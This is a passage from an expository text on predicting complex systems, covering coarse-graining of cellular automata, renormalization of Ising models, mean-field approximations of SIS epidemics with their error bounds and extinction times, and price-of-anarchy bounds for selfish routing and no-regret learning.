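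The discarded detail still affects how Rule 146 evolves. Israeli and Goldenfeld show that changing a few cells can alter more and more of the row over time, but if the change leaves the starting blocks' values the same, the coarse row stays the same too. But Rule 128 describes only long runs of 1s. In a random start, one block in eight is 111, and three steps later only one in 512 is. The coarse row soon consists almost entirely of 0s, while Rule 146 continues to produce disorder.

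### What the 240 successes are worth

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 they failed to coarse-grain are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. Rule 30 is one of Zwirn and Delahaye's candidates for irreducibility, but Rule 154 belongs to one of Wolfram's simpler classes, so failure to coarse-grain a rule isn't a reliable sign of its complexity.

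The failure to find coarse-grainings for 16 of the elementary rules may only reflect a lack of computing power. There are 65,534 ways to map each block of four cells to a single 0 or 1 without giving every block the same value, and more than four billion for blocks of five. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used a search that abandons a candidate as soon as it violates the condition for a valid coarse-graining. On a laptop, they checked every pair of elementary rules for blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings but none for the 16 rules, and they know of no way to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

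The number 240 is less impressive than it sounds because some of the reductions are trivial. For example, no step of Rule 110 can produce the pattern 01010. If *P* turns that block into 1 and all other five-cell blocks into 0, every coarse cell is 0 after the start, so Rule 110 reduces to Rule 0, which turns everything into 0. We learn almost nothing about Rule 110 from this reduction except that 01010 never reappears.

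Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge this and offer a better example in their longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Albert and Culik's universal automaton, which has 14 states per cell, reduces to one in which every cell copies itself. The coarse version tracks three kinds of persistent structure. However, Albert and Culik's design leaves part of the rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with an instruction to copy.

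They also point out that an automaton could run Rule 110 and Rule 128 side by side in the same cells. Ignoring the Rule 110 part gives a simple and correct coarse description, but only by leaving out everything that was hard to predict. *Mastering Uncertainty* cites their work in its argument against irreducibility, but their results support only the weaker claim that *some* questions about an irreducible system can be easy. Forecasters have to check case by case whether those are the questions they care about.

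A coarse-grained description of a system can sometimes be updated without the details it leaves out. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells in pairs and keep only the number of cars in each pair. Later counts can be computed from the current counts alone, so one can track empty road, flowing traffic and jams without knowing which of the two cells a lone car occupies.

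### Removing every second spin

*Renormalization* means repeating a coarse-graining many times and tracking how the system's parameters change. The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of tiny magnets called spins, each pointing up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to agree. The probability of an arrangement of spins is proportional to e^(*KS*), where *S* is the number of neighbouring pairs that agree minus the number that disagree. The coupling *K* measures how strongly neighbours influence each other relative to the temperature.

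Now remove every second spin. What coupling *K*′ would give the remaining spins the same statistics as before? Consider one removed spin and the two on either side of it:

- If the outer spins agree, the middle one either agrees with both or disagrees with both. The two cases have a total weight of e^(2*K*) + e^(−2*K*).
- If the outer spins differ, the middle one always agrees with exactly one of them. Each case has weight 1, for a total of 2.

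With a direct coupling *K*′, agreement would be e^(2*K*′) times as likely as disagreement. Setting this equal to the ratio of the two totals and rearranging gives

tanh *K*′ = tanh² *K*

The table starts from *K* = 1 and repeats the step four times.

| Original distance between remaining neighbours | Coupling | Chance that they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 67% |
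| 8 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 16 | 0.01 | 51% |

The coupling shrinks toward zero from any finite starting value, because tanh *K* is less than 1 and gets smaller each time coarse-graining squares it. The spins therefore do not line up over long distances at any temperature above absolute zero. This result holds for an infinite chain and requires no simulation.

A weak magnetic field that favours "up" grows instead. When *K* starts at 1, the same calculation multiplies the field by about 1.96 at the first step, 1.87 at the second, and about 7.4 in total. Physicists call a parameter *relevant* if it grows under repeated coarse-graining and *irrelevant* if it shrinks. Without a field, chains with couplings of 1 and 0.5 look the same at large enough scales.

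### Universality

On a two-dimensional grid, removing spins creates new couplings between spins further apart, so one short formula no longer describes the process. Unlike the chain, the grid has a critical coupling. Below it, the coupling fades as spins are removed, as it does in the chain, while above it the coupling grows and most of the spins line up. At the critical value, the pattern of up and down regions looks statistically the same at every scale.

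Near the critical point, only two of the magnet's parameters are relevant, the distance from the critical temperature and the magnetic field. The effects of all other details shrink under coarse-graining. Systems that differ only in these irrelevant details therefore share the same large-scale behaviour, a property called *universality*. According to Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, the Ising model near its critical point describes fluctuations in magnets, in fluids on the verge of boiling, and in pairs of liquids that only just mix.

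These systems share *critical exponents*, the powers that describe how quantities change near the critical point. The exponents follow from how fast the relevant parameters grow with scale. In the two-dimensional Ising model, doubling the scale doubles the distance from the critical temperature. A system half as far from that temperature as another therefore matches it after one doubling, so its regions of similar spins must be twice as wide.

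Universality doesn't extend to the threshold. Just below the critical temperature, the overall magnetisation is proportional to the distance from that temperature raised to the power 1/8 on square, triangular and honeycomb grids. But the critical coupling is 0.44 on the square grid, 0.27 on the triangular one and 0.66 on the honeycomb. Details that are irrelevant to the exponent therefore affect where the transition happens, which is usually what a safety official needs to know. Researchers found the critical density in Pamplona's square, for example, by observing the crowd.

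### Does universality explain anything?

The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that universality needs its own kind of explanation. We could derive a fluid's behaviour from its molecules and a magnet's from its atoms, and still not know why the two have the same exponents. For Batterman, the explanation is the renormalization argument showing that their differences don't matter. He also emphasises that the argument treats the system as infinite, since only an infinite system has a perfectly sharp transition. He therefore doubts that this is an ordinary explanation in terms of parts.

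A reductionist can reply that the argument does start from the parts. The fluid and the magnet both have short-range interactions, the same number of dimensions and a similar symmetry between their two states, and renormalization derives the exponents from these common features. On this view, treating the system as infinite is an approximation, because the transition in a real magnet spreads over a range of temperatures too narrow to notice.

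The reply seems right about the derivation, since removing spins from the chain used only the spins' own probabilities. Batterman still has a point about explanation, because deriving each case separately wouldn't reveal what the cases have in common. Size also matters more for crowds than for magnets. A crowd of a few thousand has far fewer people than a magnet has atoms, so any transition in it could be visibly gradual.

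### Why few combinations of parameters matter

*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of compression. In the first, a few coarse variables are enough to predict the system, as in Israeli and Goldenfeld's blocks. In the second, the outcome depends on only a few combinations of the microscopic parameters.

Machta and colleagues studied the second kind using the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how easily one could detect a small change in each combination of parameters from data. In their first model, particles hop along a line, and seven parameters set the rates at which a particle stays put or jumps up to three sites in either direction. After one step, changes in all seven are equally easy to detect from the particles' positions. After several steps, the three combinations easiest to detect are the rate at which the number of particles grows, their average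 drift, and how fast they spread out. The finer details of the jumps become harder and harder to detect, because the distribution of the sum of many random steps approaches a bell curve whatever the individual steps look like.

The second model is a 64-by-64 Ising grid at its critical point, with 13 parameters for the field and the couplings between nearby spins. As the researchers observed fewer spins, spaced further apart, only two combinations of parameters remained easy to measure. These were the two that renormalization identifies as relevant.

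We can't learn the angle between the bonds of a water molecule by watching something diffuse through water, but we also don't need that angle to predict the diffusion. Machta and colleagues report similar hierarchies in models of radioactive decay, a neural network and signalling inside cells. In some models, measuring the least important parameter combination they plot would take about 10¹⁰ times as much data as measuring the most important one.

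This is encouraging for someone who has to guess a dozen parameters of an agent-based model, because many of the guesses may hardly affect the result. But Machta and colleagues caution that many models outside physics have no clear gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the whole, so modellers can't derive a smaller model systematically. The hierarchy also depends on what one observes, and it disappears in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time.

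### A gas that is hard only in detail

A *lattice gas* is a cellular automaton in which particles move along grid lines and change direction when they collide. In the simplest version, on a square grid, two particles that meet head-on leave at right angles to their original paths. In *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, Moore and Nordahl show how to aim particles so that their collisions act as logic gates. A particle's presence stands for "true" and its absence for "false". One arrangement sends out a particle only if two others both arrive, and another sends one out only if a given particle doesn't arrive.

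These gates are enough to build any logic circuit, so predicting whether a particle will occupy a given site is P-complete, like predicting Rule 110. Moore and Nordahl prove the same for a gas on a triangular grid. Yet at large scales the average motion of the triangular-grid gas follows the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow.

Moore and Nordahl show that averages can be easy to predict even when the underlying particles are hard to predict. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed a universal automaton based on colliding billiard balls, and its large-scale limit is the heat equation, which is linear and easy to predict. But Moore and Nordahl suspect, though they have not proved, that turbulence has to be computed step by step. A fast method for the gas would give a fast method for the fluid, because we could represent the fluid by particles, predict them and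 take averages, although the reverse need not hold. Fluid equations greatly reduce the number of quantities to track, but may not let us skip time steps.

### When a coarse level is closed

A coarse description is most useful if it contains enough information to predict its own future. The number of rioters in Granovetter's crowd meets this condition, because the number willing to riot next depends only on how many are rioting now. If people could see only their neighbours, the number alone would no longer be enough, because two crowds with ten rioters each could develop differently depending on where the rioters stood.

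*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general definition. Here *X* is the detailed process and *Z* the coarse one. The first step groups together all histories of *X* that give the same probabilities for the future of *Z*. These groups keep every detail of *X* that helps predict *Z*. The second step does the same using only histories of *Z*. If the second grouping predicts *Z* as well as the first, *Z* is *informationally closed*, and examining *X* wouldn't improve the forecast.

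They also define *causal closure*, which holds when setting the coarse variables guarantees particular coarse outcomes. Their example is software, where a program that computes *c* = *a* + *b* gives the same *c* whatever the individual electrons in the transistors are doing.

A closed level has enough information to predict its own behaviour, but the comparison with software also shows that the prediction can still be hard to compute, since the halting problem is undecidable however well the hardware shields a program from physical detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld give a small example in which they group the cells of Rule 110 into blocks of six. The difference between two of the 64 possible blocks has no effect on the rule's long-run behaviour, and merging them gives a closed automaton with 63 states that is as complex as Rule 110.

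### No recipe for the right variables

A computer can search through the possible coarse-grainings of a cellular automaton, but no general method finds useful variables for an arbitrary system. In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, Palessandro (2026) constructs an infinite system with a complete list of candidate variables. Deciding whether a given variable there will ever become necessary for predicting a chosen quantity is equivalent to the halting problem, so no algorithm can do it for every variable. In a finite system, an exhaustive search could in principle give the answer.

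Physics has the same difficulty with patterns in real materials. A fluid heated from below starts to circulate in regular columns once the temperature difference passes a critical value. Rupe and Crutchfield (2023), in *On Principles of Emergent Organization*, explain that theory predicts many such patterns just above the point where they first form. But no general theory predicts what will form when a system is driven much harder, as in a hurricane. They propose learning the variables from data instead.

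The case for universality in social systems is weaker still. Renormalization has succeeded most clearly in systems with huge numbers of similar parts that interact over short distances under fixed rules. People differ from one another, communicate over long distances and change their behaviour when they read a forecast. *Mastering Uncertainty* nevertheless claims that ecosystems, brains and markets show universal warning signs before a sudden transition, such as slower recovery from shocks and larger fluctuations.

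Its author, the physicist Didier Sornette, draws much of the evidence about markets from his own group's work, including warnings it issued before the peak in American house prices in 2006 and before large falls in Chinese shares. He doesn't say how many of the group's warnings were false alarms, so we can't judge the method's reliability from these successes. Even reliable warning signs wouldn't amount to universality as physicists use the term, which would require markets with different traders and rules to show the same exponents as they approached a crash.

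## Mean-field equations and where they fail

The most common coarse description of a large population is the share of individuals in some state. A *mean-field approximation* is a set of equations for such shares that treats each individual as responding to the population average rather than to particular neighbours. This section applies it to one model, in which an infection spreads by contact and wears off at a constant rate. Nåsell (2022) notes in *Approximations of the Quasi-Stationary Distribution of a Logistic SIS Model* that the model also describes the spread of rumours and a particular chemical reaction. It would also suit a habit that people pick up from each other and later drop.

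### From individual rules to one equation

In the *SIS model*, each of *N* individuals is either susceptible or infected, and anyone who recovers is immediately susceptible again. An infected individual recovers at rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. While infected, an individual contacts others at rate β, choosing them at random from the whole population, and infects any who are susceptible.

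If a share *i* is infected, the *Ni* infected individuals make β*Ni* contacts per unit of time, and a fraction 1 − *i* of those contacts reach someone susceptible. New infections therefore occur at rate β*Ni*(1 − *i*) and recoveries at rate γ*Ni*. Each event changes the share by 1/*N*. The mean-field equation treats the expected change as if it were the actual one:

d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*) − γ*i*

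The infected share stops changing at *i* = 0 and at *i* = 1 − γ/β. The second value is positive only if β is greater than γ, that is, when one infected individual in a healthy population infects more than one other on average before recovering. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the share settles at 50 per cent. Starting from 1 per cent, it reaches 38 per cent after five average infection lengths and 49.9 per cent after ten.

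Even with random contacts, the equation slightly overstates the average infected share over many runs. New infections depend on the average of *i* − *i*², but the equation replaces the average of *i*² with the square of the average of *i*, which is smaller whenever the runs differ. *An elementary proof of convergence to the mean-field equations* (Armbruster and Beck, 2015) proves that the equation never understates the expected infected share, so its error is on the safer side when the infection is the concern.

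### Kurtz's theorem and the size of the error

The mathematician Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 and 1971 that the random process approaches the equation's solution as the population grows. If both start at the same share, the probability that the random share stays within any given margin of the solution throughout any fixed period approaches 1 as *N* increases.

Swart (2017), in *A Course in Interacting Particle Systems*, derives the SIS case by checking two quantities. The first is the expected change per unit of time, which has to match the right-hand side of the equation. The second is the variance that random events add per unit of time, which has to vanish as *N* grows. There are about *N* events per unit of time, and each adds 1/*N*², so the total is

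[β*i*(1 − *i*) + γ*i*]/*N*

We can use this to calculate the typical error. With β = 2 and γ = 1, chance adds 1/*N* to the variance of the infected share per unit of time when half the population is infected. Under the equation, small deviations from one half shrink at rate 1, so the variance, which is a squared deviation, shrinks at rate 2. The two effects balance when the variance is 0.5/*N*, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.5/*N*).

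That is 0.07 for 100 individuals and 0.007 for 10,000. About 95 per cent of the time, the share is therefore between roughly 36 and 64 per cent in the smaller population and within 1.4 percentage points of one half in the larger. The average over runs is much closer to the equation's prediction of one half. For 100 individuals it is about 49 per cent, and *Differential equation approximations of stochastic network processes* (2011) proves that the difference is of order 1/*N*.

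### Extinction

In any finite population the infection eventually dies out, because there is always some chance that everyone recovers before passing it on, after which nobody is left to spread it. The equation instead predicts that half the population stays infected forever.

The time to extinction depends heavily on *N*. The infection can disappear only when exactly one individual has it and recovers. Once the process has settled into its usual fluctuations, the time to extinction therefore follows an exponential distribution whose rate is γ times the probability that exactly one individual is infected (*Stochastic Time to Extinction of an SIQS Epidemic Model with Quiescence*, 2025). For *N* = 100 and β/γ = 2, Nåsell's formulas put this probability at about 8 in a billion. The infection then lasts about 125 million units of time on average, or more than two million years if each case lasts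 a week. A group of 20 that starts with ten infected members loses the infection after 68 units on average, or about 16 months.

So extinction is a practical concern for a small office but not for a town, unless the infection has only just arrived. Suppose that one newcomer is infected. The equation gives certain growth from a share of 1/*N*, but in the random process the infection dies out early about half the time. To see this, let *q* be the probability that a chain of infections from one individual dies out while nearly everyone else is susceptible. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the next event is a recovery with probability 1/3 and a new infection with probability 2/3. A new infection leaves two chains that must both die out, so

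*q* = 1/3 + (2/3)*q*²

The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller is the probability that a single newcomer fails to start an outbreak. Ten separate newcomers would all fail only about once in a thousand times.

This is consistent with Kurtz's theorem. A single newcomer's starting share approaches zero as *N* grows, so the theorem implies only that the share stays negligible over any fixed period. *Convergence to equilibrium for density dependent Markov jump processes* (2025) makes the same point about a new species entering an established population. A forecaster needs to calculate *q* to find out whether an outbreak will take hold, and can use the equation to predict how large it will become if it does.

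### Near the threshold

The same balance of noise and pull gives a standard deviation of √(γ/(β*N*)) for any β above γ. For 10,000 individuals with β = 1.01 and γ = 1, the equation predicts 99 infections. The standard deviation is about 100, so ordinary fluctuations can end the outbreak.

A larger population narrows the range of β in which this happens, but only in proportion to 1/√*N*. Among a million individuals, fluctuations are as large as the predicted level when β = 1.001. These fluctuations are an example of the critical behaviour described in the previous section. When β equals γ, the equation predicts a slow decline that never reaches zero, but the expected time to extinction in the random process is of order √*N*, according to *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic* (2013).

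An obvious repair is to add random noise to the equation and treat the share as a continuous quantity. Physicists call the result the Fokker–Planck approximation. In *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, Doering, Sargsyan and Sander show that it gives valid extinction times only quite near the threshold. With β = 2 and γ = 1, for instance, the true time grows roughly as e^(0.193*N*), while the approximation gives e^(0.189*N*). For 1,000 individuals, this small difference in the exponents makes the estimate about 60 times too short.

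### Two neighbours instead of everyone

So far, everyone could meet everyone else. Suppose instead that the individuals are in a long line and each contacts only its two neighbours, at rate β/2 each. The other individual rules stay the same, and the mean-field equation also stays the same if we still treat everyone as responding to the average.

Swart estimates numerically that the threshold rate per neighbour is 1.6489 when γ = 1. Doubling this gives a threshold for β/γ of about 3.3, whereas the mean-field equation puts it at 1. The best proved upper bound, according to Swart, is 3.88. If β/γ is 3, the equation predicts that two-thirds of the population will stay infected, but on the line the infection disappears. A larger population wouldn't remove this disagreement, since the estimate is already for an infinite line.

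The mean-field equation fails because infected individuals cluster. A newly infected individual caught the infection from a neighbour who is probably still infected, so many of the new case's contacts are already infected. In an unbroken row of 100 infected individuals, only the two at the ends can infect anyone, while all 100 can recover.

*Pair approximation* accounts for some of this clustering by also tracking neighbouring pairs. Dickman, Grandi and colleagues work it out for this process in *Theory of the NO+CO Surface Reaction Model*. The threshold follows from looking at the few cases that remain when the infection is almost gone. Set γ = 1, and let *c* be the probability that a given neighbour of an infected individual is also infected.

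1. Infected individuals make contacts at rate β, and a fraction 1 − *c* of these reach someone susceptible. For the number of cases to stay constant, β(1 − *c*) must equal 1.
2. Each new case creates one infected pair, consisting of the new case and the neighbour who infected it. New pairs therefore appear at rate β(1 − *c*) per case, which is 1.
3. On a line, there are *c* infected pairs per case. A pair ends when either member recovers, so pairs disappear at rate 2*c* per case.
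4. The number of pairs stays constant if 2*c* = 1. Hence *c* is one half and β is 2.

The approximation is in step 2, which ignores the possibility that a new case already has an infected neighbour on its other side and so creates a second pair. Pair approximation treats this possibility as negligible when cases are rare, but even then infected individuals often have only a small gap between them.

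| Method, for a line | Threshold for β/γ | Share infected in the long run if β/γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field equation | 1 | 67% |
| Pair approximation | 2 | 50% |
| Numerical estimate | about 3.3 | 0 |

Mean-field equations become more accurate as the number of neighbours grows. On a grid in *d* dimensions, where everyone has 2*d* neighbours, pair approximation puts the threshold at 2*d*/(2*d* − 1), which approaches the mean-field value of 1 as *d* increases.

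Tracking pairs can also miss a pattern entirely. Dickman and colleagues mainly studied a reaction between nitric oxide and carbon monoxide on a metal surface. On a square grid, pair approximation predicted that the reaction could continue indefinitely, but in simulations it always stopped because nitrogen atoms filled alternate sites, like the squares of one colour on a chessboard, and blocked the surface. The approximation gave the right result only after the researchers allowed the two sets of sites to differ. They did this because earlier simulations had revealed the pattern, so their success doesn't show that pair approximation would have revealed it without simulations.

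### Uneven contacts

Some people have far more contacts than others, and this can make an infection persist more easily than the simple equation implies. People with many contacts are more likely to catch the infection and then pass it to more others. If each person has a fixed number of contacts *k* but the contacts themselves are otherwise random, a mean-field calculation puts the threshold for β/γ at

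(mean of *k*)² / (mean of *k*²)

Here β is the average person's total contact rate. The threshold is 1 if everyone has the same number of contacts. In a population of 1,000 in which 990 people have five contacts each and ten have 500, the mean is about 10, the mean square is about 2,525, and the threshold is only 0.04. In a *scale-free* network, a few hubs have enormous numbers of contacts, and the mean square can grow without limit as the network gets larger. The threshold then approaches zero.

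This formula is an approximation. It treats everyone's contacts as if they were redrawn at each moment, so it leaves out the way a hub can infect its contacts, recover, and be reinfected by them. Ward, Timár and Simon (2025), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Dynamics on Networks*, attribute a controversy over the threshold in scale-free networks to the use of mean-field approximations. Hubs do seem to lower the threshold in general, but the formula may give the wrong value for a particular network.

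### Error bounds on networks

Ward and colleagues show where the error enters by averaging the exact random process. Their smallest example has three people in a line. If we record only how many are infected, the eight microstates reduce to four. But when one person is infected, the risk of a second infection depends on which person it is. The middle person has two susceptible neighbours, and each end person has one. The coarse description uses the average, 4/3, which is wrong in every case. Recording the middle person separately removes this error but requires six states instead of four.

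*Markov processes on quasi-random graphs* (Keliger, 2021) identifies exactly when the simple equation works for large networks. The result covers processes in which an individual's rate of change depends linearly on its neighbours' states, as in SIS. The equation is guaranteed to be the large-population limit over a fixed period if and only if the networks are *quasi-random*, meaning that the number of links between any two large groups is close to what their sizes alone would suggest. A city divided into districts with little contact between them is not quasi-random. The average number of contacts must also grow without limit as the population grows, which is why adding people to the line never helps.

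Dionigi and Keliger (2025), in *The effects of initial conditions on the accuracy of mean-field approximations*, allow for such districts. They divide the population into communities, link people at random with probabilities that depend on their communities, and use one set of equations per community. If *d* is the average number of contacts, the error over a fixed period depends on who is infected at the start:

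- If the infection starts out spread fairly evenly within each community, the error is of the order of 1/√*N* or 1/*d*, whichever is larger.
- For other starting patterns, it can be as large as order 1/√*d*.

For a million people with 100 contacts each, 1/√*N* is 0.001, 1/*d* is 0.01 and 1/√*d* is 0.1. These numbers are only a guide to how the error scales, because each must be multiplied by a constant that depends on the process and the length of the forecast. Still, they suggest that the number of contacts can matter much more than the number of people.

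Dionigi and Keliger prove that both bounds are the best possible. Somebody could reach the worse one by studying the network before choosing the starting states, for instance by placing susceptible people where they have unusually many infected neighbours. They argue that an adversary who explored the network one local neighbourhood at a time could not do this. Their bounds require *d* to grow at least as fast as some power of *N*. The number of friends a person has doesn't grow like this with their country's population, so it is unclear how well the bounds describe ordinary social networks.

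Another approach gives each individual its own equation for the probability of being infected. Keliger and Horváth (2022) prove in *Accuracy criterion for mean field approximations of Markov processes on hypergraphs* that this is accurate when a typical individual has many neighbours, even if more than two individuals interact at once. The approach replaces many random runs with a single calculation, but it still tracks every individual through time, so it saves much less computation than an equation for the average.

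Most of these results concern a fixed period. *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (Ying, 2026) bounds the long-run error when individuals differ from one another. The average squared error is of order 1/*N*, which matches the SIS calculation above. The example is an SIS model in which people differ in how easily they catch the infection, and an outside source keeps reintroducing it. Without that source, extinction would be the only possible long-run outcome. The theorem also assumes that the population's average returns to equilibrium from any starting point, which rules out populations with two stable outcomes. Ying discloses that GPT-5.5 generated most of the proofs and that the author checked them.

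### Near-independence and shared shocks

These equations work because individuals in a large, well-mixed population are nearly independent. Mathematicians call this *propagation of chaos*, where "chaos" means independence, not sensitivity to small errors. If individuals start out independent and each responds only to the average, then any fixed number of them become closer to independent as *N* grows. One person's infection changes the average by only 1/*N*, so it has little effect on any particular other person.

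In the SIS example, if individuals were independent and each had a probability of one half of being infected, the variance of the infected share would be 0.25/*N*. It is actually 0.5/*N*. The difference comes from the remaining dependence between individuals, a correlation of about 1/*N* for each pair, or 0.01 in a population of 100. This correlation is tiny, but there are so many pairs that it doubles the variance.

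A proof of near-independence may hold only for short forecasts. *Mean-field limits for interacting particle systems on general adaptive dynamical networks* (2026) covers populations whose links change in response to their members' behaviour. It bounds the error for each individual by a constant divided by √*N*, but the constant grows at least exponentially with the length of the forecast. This is an upper bound, so the true error may grow more slowly.

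Shared shocks keep individuals correlated, however large the population. Ying gives the extreme case, in which everyone is always in the same state. Each individual is in state 1 with probability *p*, so a forecast of *p* is right for every individual, but the share of the population in state 1 is always 0 or 1. With a much weaker correlation of 0.05 between each pair of individuals, and each infected with probability one half, the standard deviation of the infected share still can't fall below 0.11 for any *N*. For 10,000 individuals, that is about 16 times the SIS value. Copies of one AI model could be correlated in this way if they all make the same mistake on the same input.

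The equation is still useful if we can identify the shock. Suppose γ is 1 and the weather sets β for everyone, at 1.5 in a warm winter and 2.5 in a cold one, and the two kinds of winter are equally likely. The infected share settles near 33 per cent in a warm winter and 60 per cent in a cold one. Putting the average β of 2 into the equation gives 50 per cent, which is wrong for both. A forecaster should solve the equation once for each kind of winter and report both results with their probabilities.

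### Agents that plan

People who expect an epidemic may cut back on contacts, so β depends on their forecast of *i*. *Mean-field games* extend the method to such agents. The modeller starts with a possible future path for the population average and works out each agent's best plan if the average follows that path. If everyone adopts their best plan, the average follows a new path. If the new path matches the original, that path is an equilibrium, a fixed point like the correct announcements discussed earlier.

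For a simplified example with γ = 1, suppose that when people expect a long-run share *p* of the population to be infected, their best choice is a contact rate of β = 4(1 − *p*). The resulting infected share is 1 − 1/β. If *p* is one half, people choose β = 2 and half of them are infected, as expected, so we have found an equilibrium without simulating anyone's decisions.

The calculation doesn't show that people will reach this equilibrium. If they expect the latest outcome to repeat, their expectations can swing back and forth, as with the beachgoers. If people start by expecting 25 per cent, the share alternates between 67 and 25 per cent.

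An equilibrium for an infinite population of identical agents is also only approximately right for a finite and varied one. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) divides the error into a part due to finite numbers and a part due to differences between agents. Sorting the agents into more groups of similar members can reduce the error from differences, but it makes each group smaller, which generally increases the error from finite numbers. Many economic models use a single "representative agent", which treats the whole population as one group and ignores the differences within it.

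## Game-theoretic bounds on what learning agents can do together

An equilibrium is a poor forecast if people never settle into it. For some systems, however, a theorem bounds how much worse off a group can be than under the best possible plan, even if its members never reach an equilibrium. The bound doesn't require predicting what anyone will do.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Everyone in a town drives to the same place by one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours if a share *x* of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so selfish drivers all take it, and everyone drives for an hour.

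If half of them took the wide road instead, they would still need an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. The average would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible. This plan is unstable because anyone on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching.

A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which nobody can reduce their own cost by changing only their own action. The *price of anarchy* is the ratio between the total cost of the worst equilibrium and the lowest achievable total cost. For Pigou's roads it is 60/45, or 4/3. According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced this measure in 1999, and Roughgarden and Tardos studied it in 2002 for road networks with many drivers who each add very little traffic. They proved that if every road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, the price of anarchy never exceeds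 4/3. Pigou's two roads reach this limit, so no larger network of this kind can have a higher ratio.

The bound depends heavily on how travel times respond to traffic. If the narrow road took *x*⁴ hours, everyone would still use it, but the best plan would send only 67 per cent of drivers there and cut the average travel time to 28 minutes. The ratio would be 2.15, and it grows without limit as the power increases. Real networks can do much better than the worst case. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimated upper bound of between 1.11 and 1.22 for the price of anarchy in Singapore.

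### A three-line proof

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that many proofs of such bounds follow one template. Let *C*ᵢ(*s*) be player *i*'s cost in outcome *s*, let *C*(*s*) be the total, and let *s*\* be the best outcome. Imagine that player *i* alone switches to the action they would take in *s*\*, while everyone else stays put, and write the resulting outcome as (*s*\*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ). The game is *(λ, μ)-smooth* if, for every outcome *s*,

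Σ *C*ᵢ(*s*\*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≤ λ*C*(*s*\*) + μ*C*(*s*)

The sum covers all players, each switching strategy alone. When λ and μ are small, players can't do one another much damage. Suppose *s* is a Nash equilibrium and μ is less than 1.

1. The total cost *C*(*s*) is the sum of the players' costs *C*ᵢ(*s*).
2. No player gains by switching alone, so each *C*ᵢ(*s*) is at most *C*ᵢ(*s*\*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ).
3. By smoothness, *C*(*s*) is therefore at most λ*C*(*s*\*) + μ*C*(*s*).

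Rearranging gives *C*(*s*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × *C*(*s*\*), so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

We can now derive the 4/3. Suppose a road's travel time equals its traffic, which is *x* at equilibrium and *y* in the best plan. One driver has a negligible effect on traffic, so the road contributes *xy* to the left-hand side of the smoothness condition. Its total cost is *x*² at equilibrium and *y*² in the best plan. Since (*y* − *x*/2)² is never negative, *xy* ≤ *y*² + *x*²/4. This is the smoothness condition with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, which gives 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. The inequality still holds if we multiply the travel time by a constant or add a constant to it.

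With only a few players, each one who switches adds noticeably to the traffic. The road then contributes up to *y*(*x* + 1), which for whole numbers is at most (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*x*², so the bound becomes 5/2. This bound applies to all *congestion games* with straight-line delays. In these games, players choose sets of resources, and each resource's delay increases with the number of players using it.

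Roughgarden gives a three-player example that reaches 5/2. Suppose there are six roads, each of which takes as many minutes as it has users. Each player can take either a pair of roads or a trio of different ones. If everyone takes their pair, nobody shares a road and each journey lasts 2 minutes. If everyone takes their trio, each player has one road alone and shares each of the other two with one other player, so each journey lasts 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 minutes. A player who switched to their pair would join one person on the first road and two on the second. Their journey would still take 2 + 3 = 5 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch.

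Some games aren't smooth for any λ and μ. In Roughgarden's example, players build the links of a network and have infinite costs if it is disconnected. A player who alone switches to their part of the optimal plan may disconnect the network, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition.

### Learning without regret

Only step 2 of the proof assumes equilibrium, and that assumption need only hold on average. A player's average *regret* over many rounds is their average cost minus the average cost they would have had from the best single action, given what everyone else did. *No-regret learning* is any way of playing for which average regret falls to zero or below as the rounds go on. A commuter without regret has done at least as well as if she had taken the road that was best in hindsight every day.

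If we average the three steps over many rounds, step 2 becomes the statement that each player's average cost is at most the cost of always playing *s*\*ᵢ, plus their average regret. The rest of the proof is unchanged:

average total cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × *C*(*s*\*) + (sum of the players' average regrets)/(1 − μ)

The last term vanishes for no-regret learners, so their average cost obeys the same bound as an equilibrium, even if their actions never converge. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) first proved bounds of this kind in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, and showed that the bounds match the ordinary price of anarchy in several broad classes of games. Roughgarden's theorem explains why the equilibrium bound also holds for no-regret learners in every smooth game.

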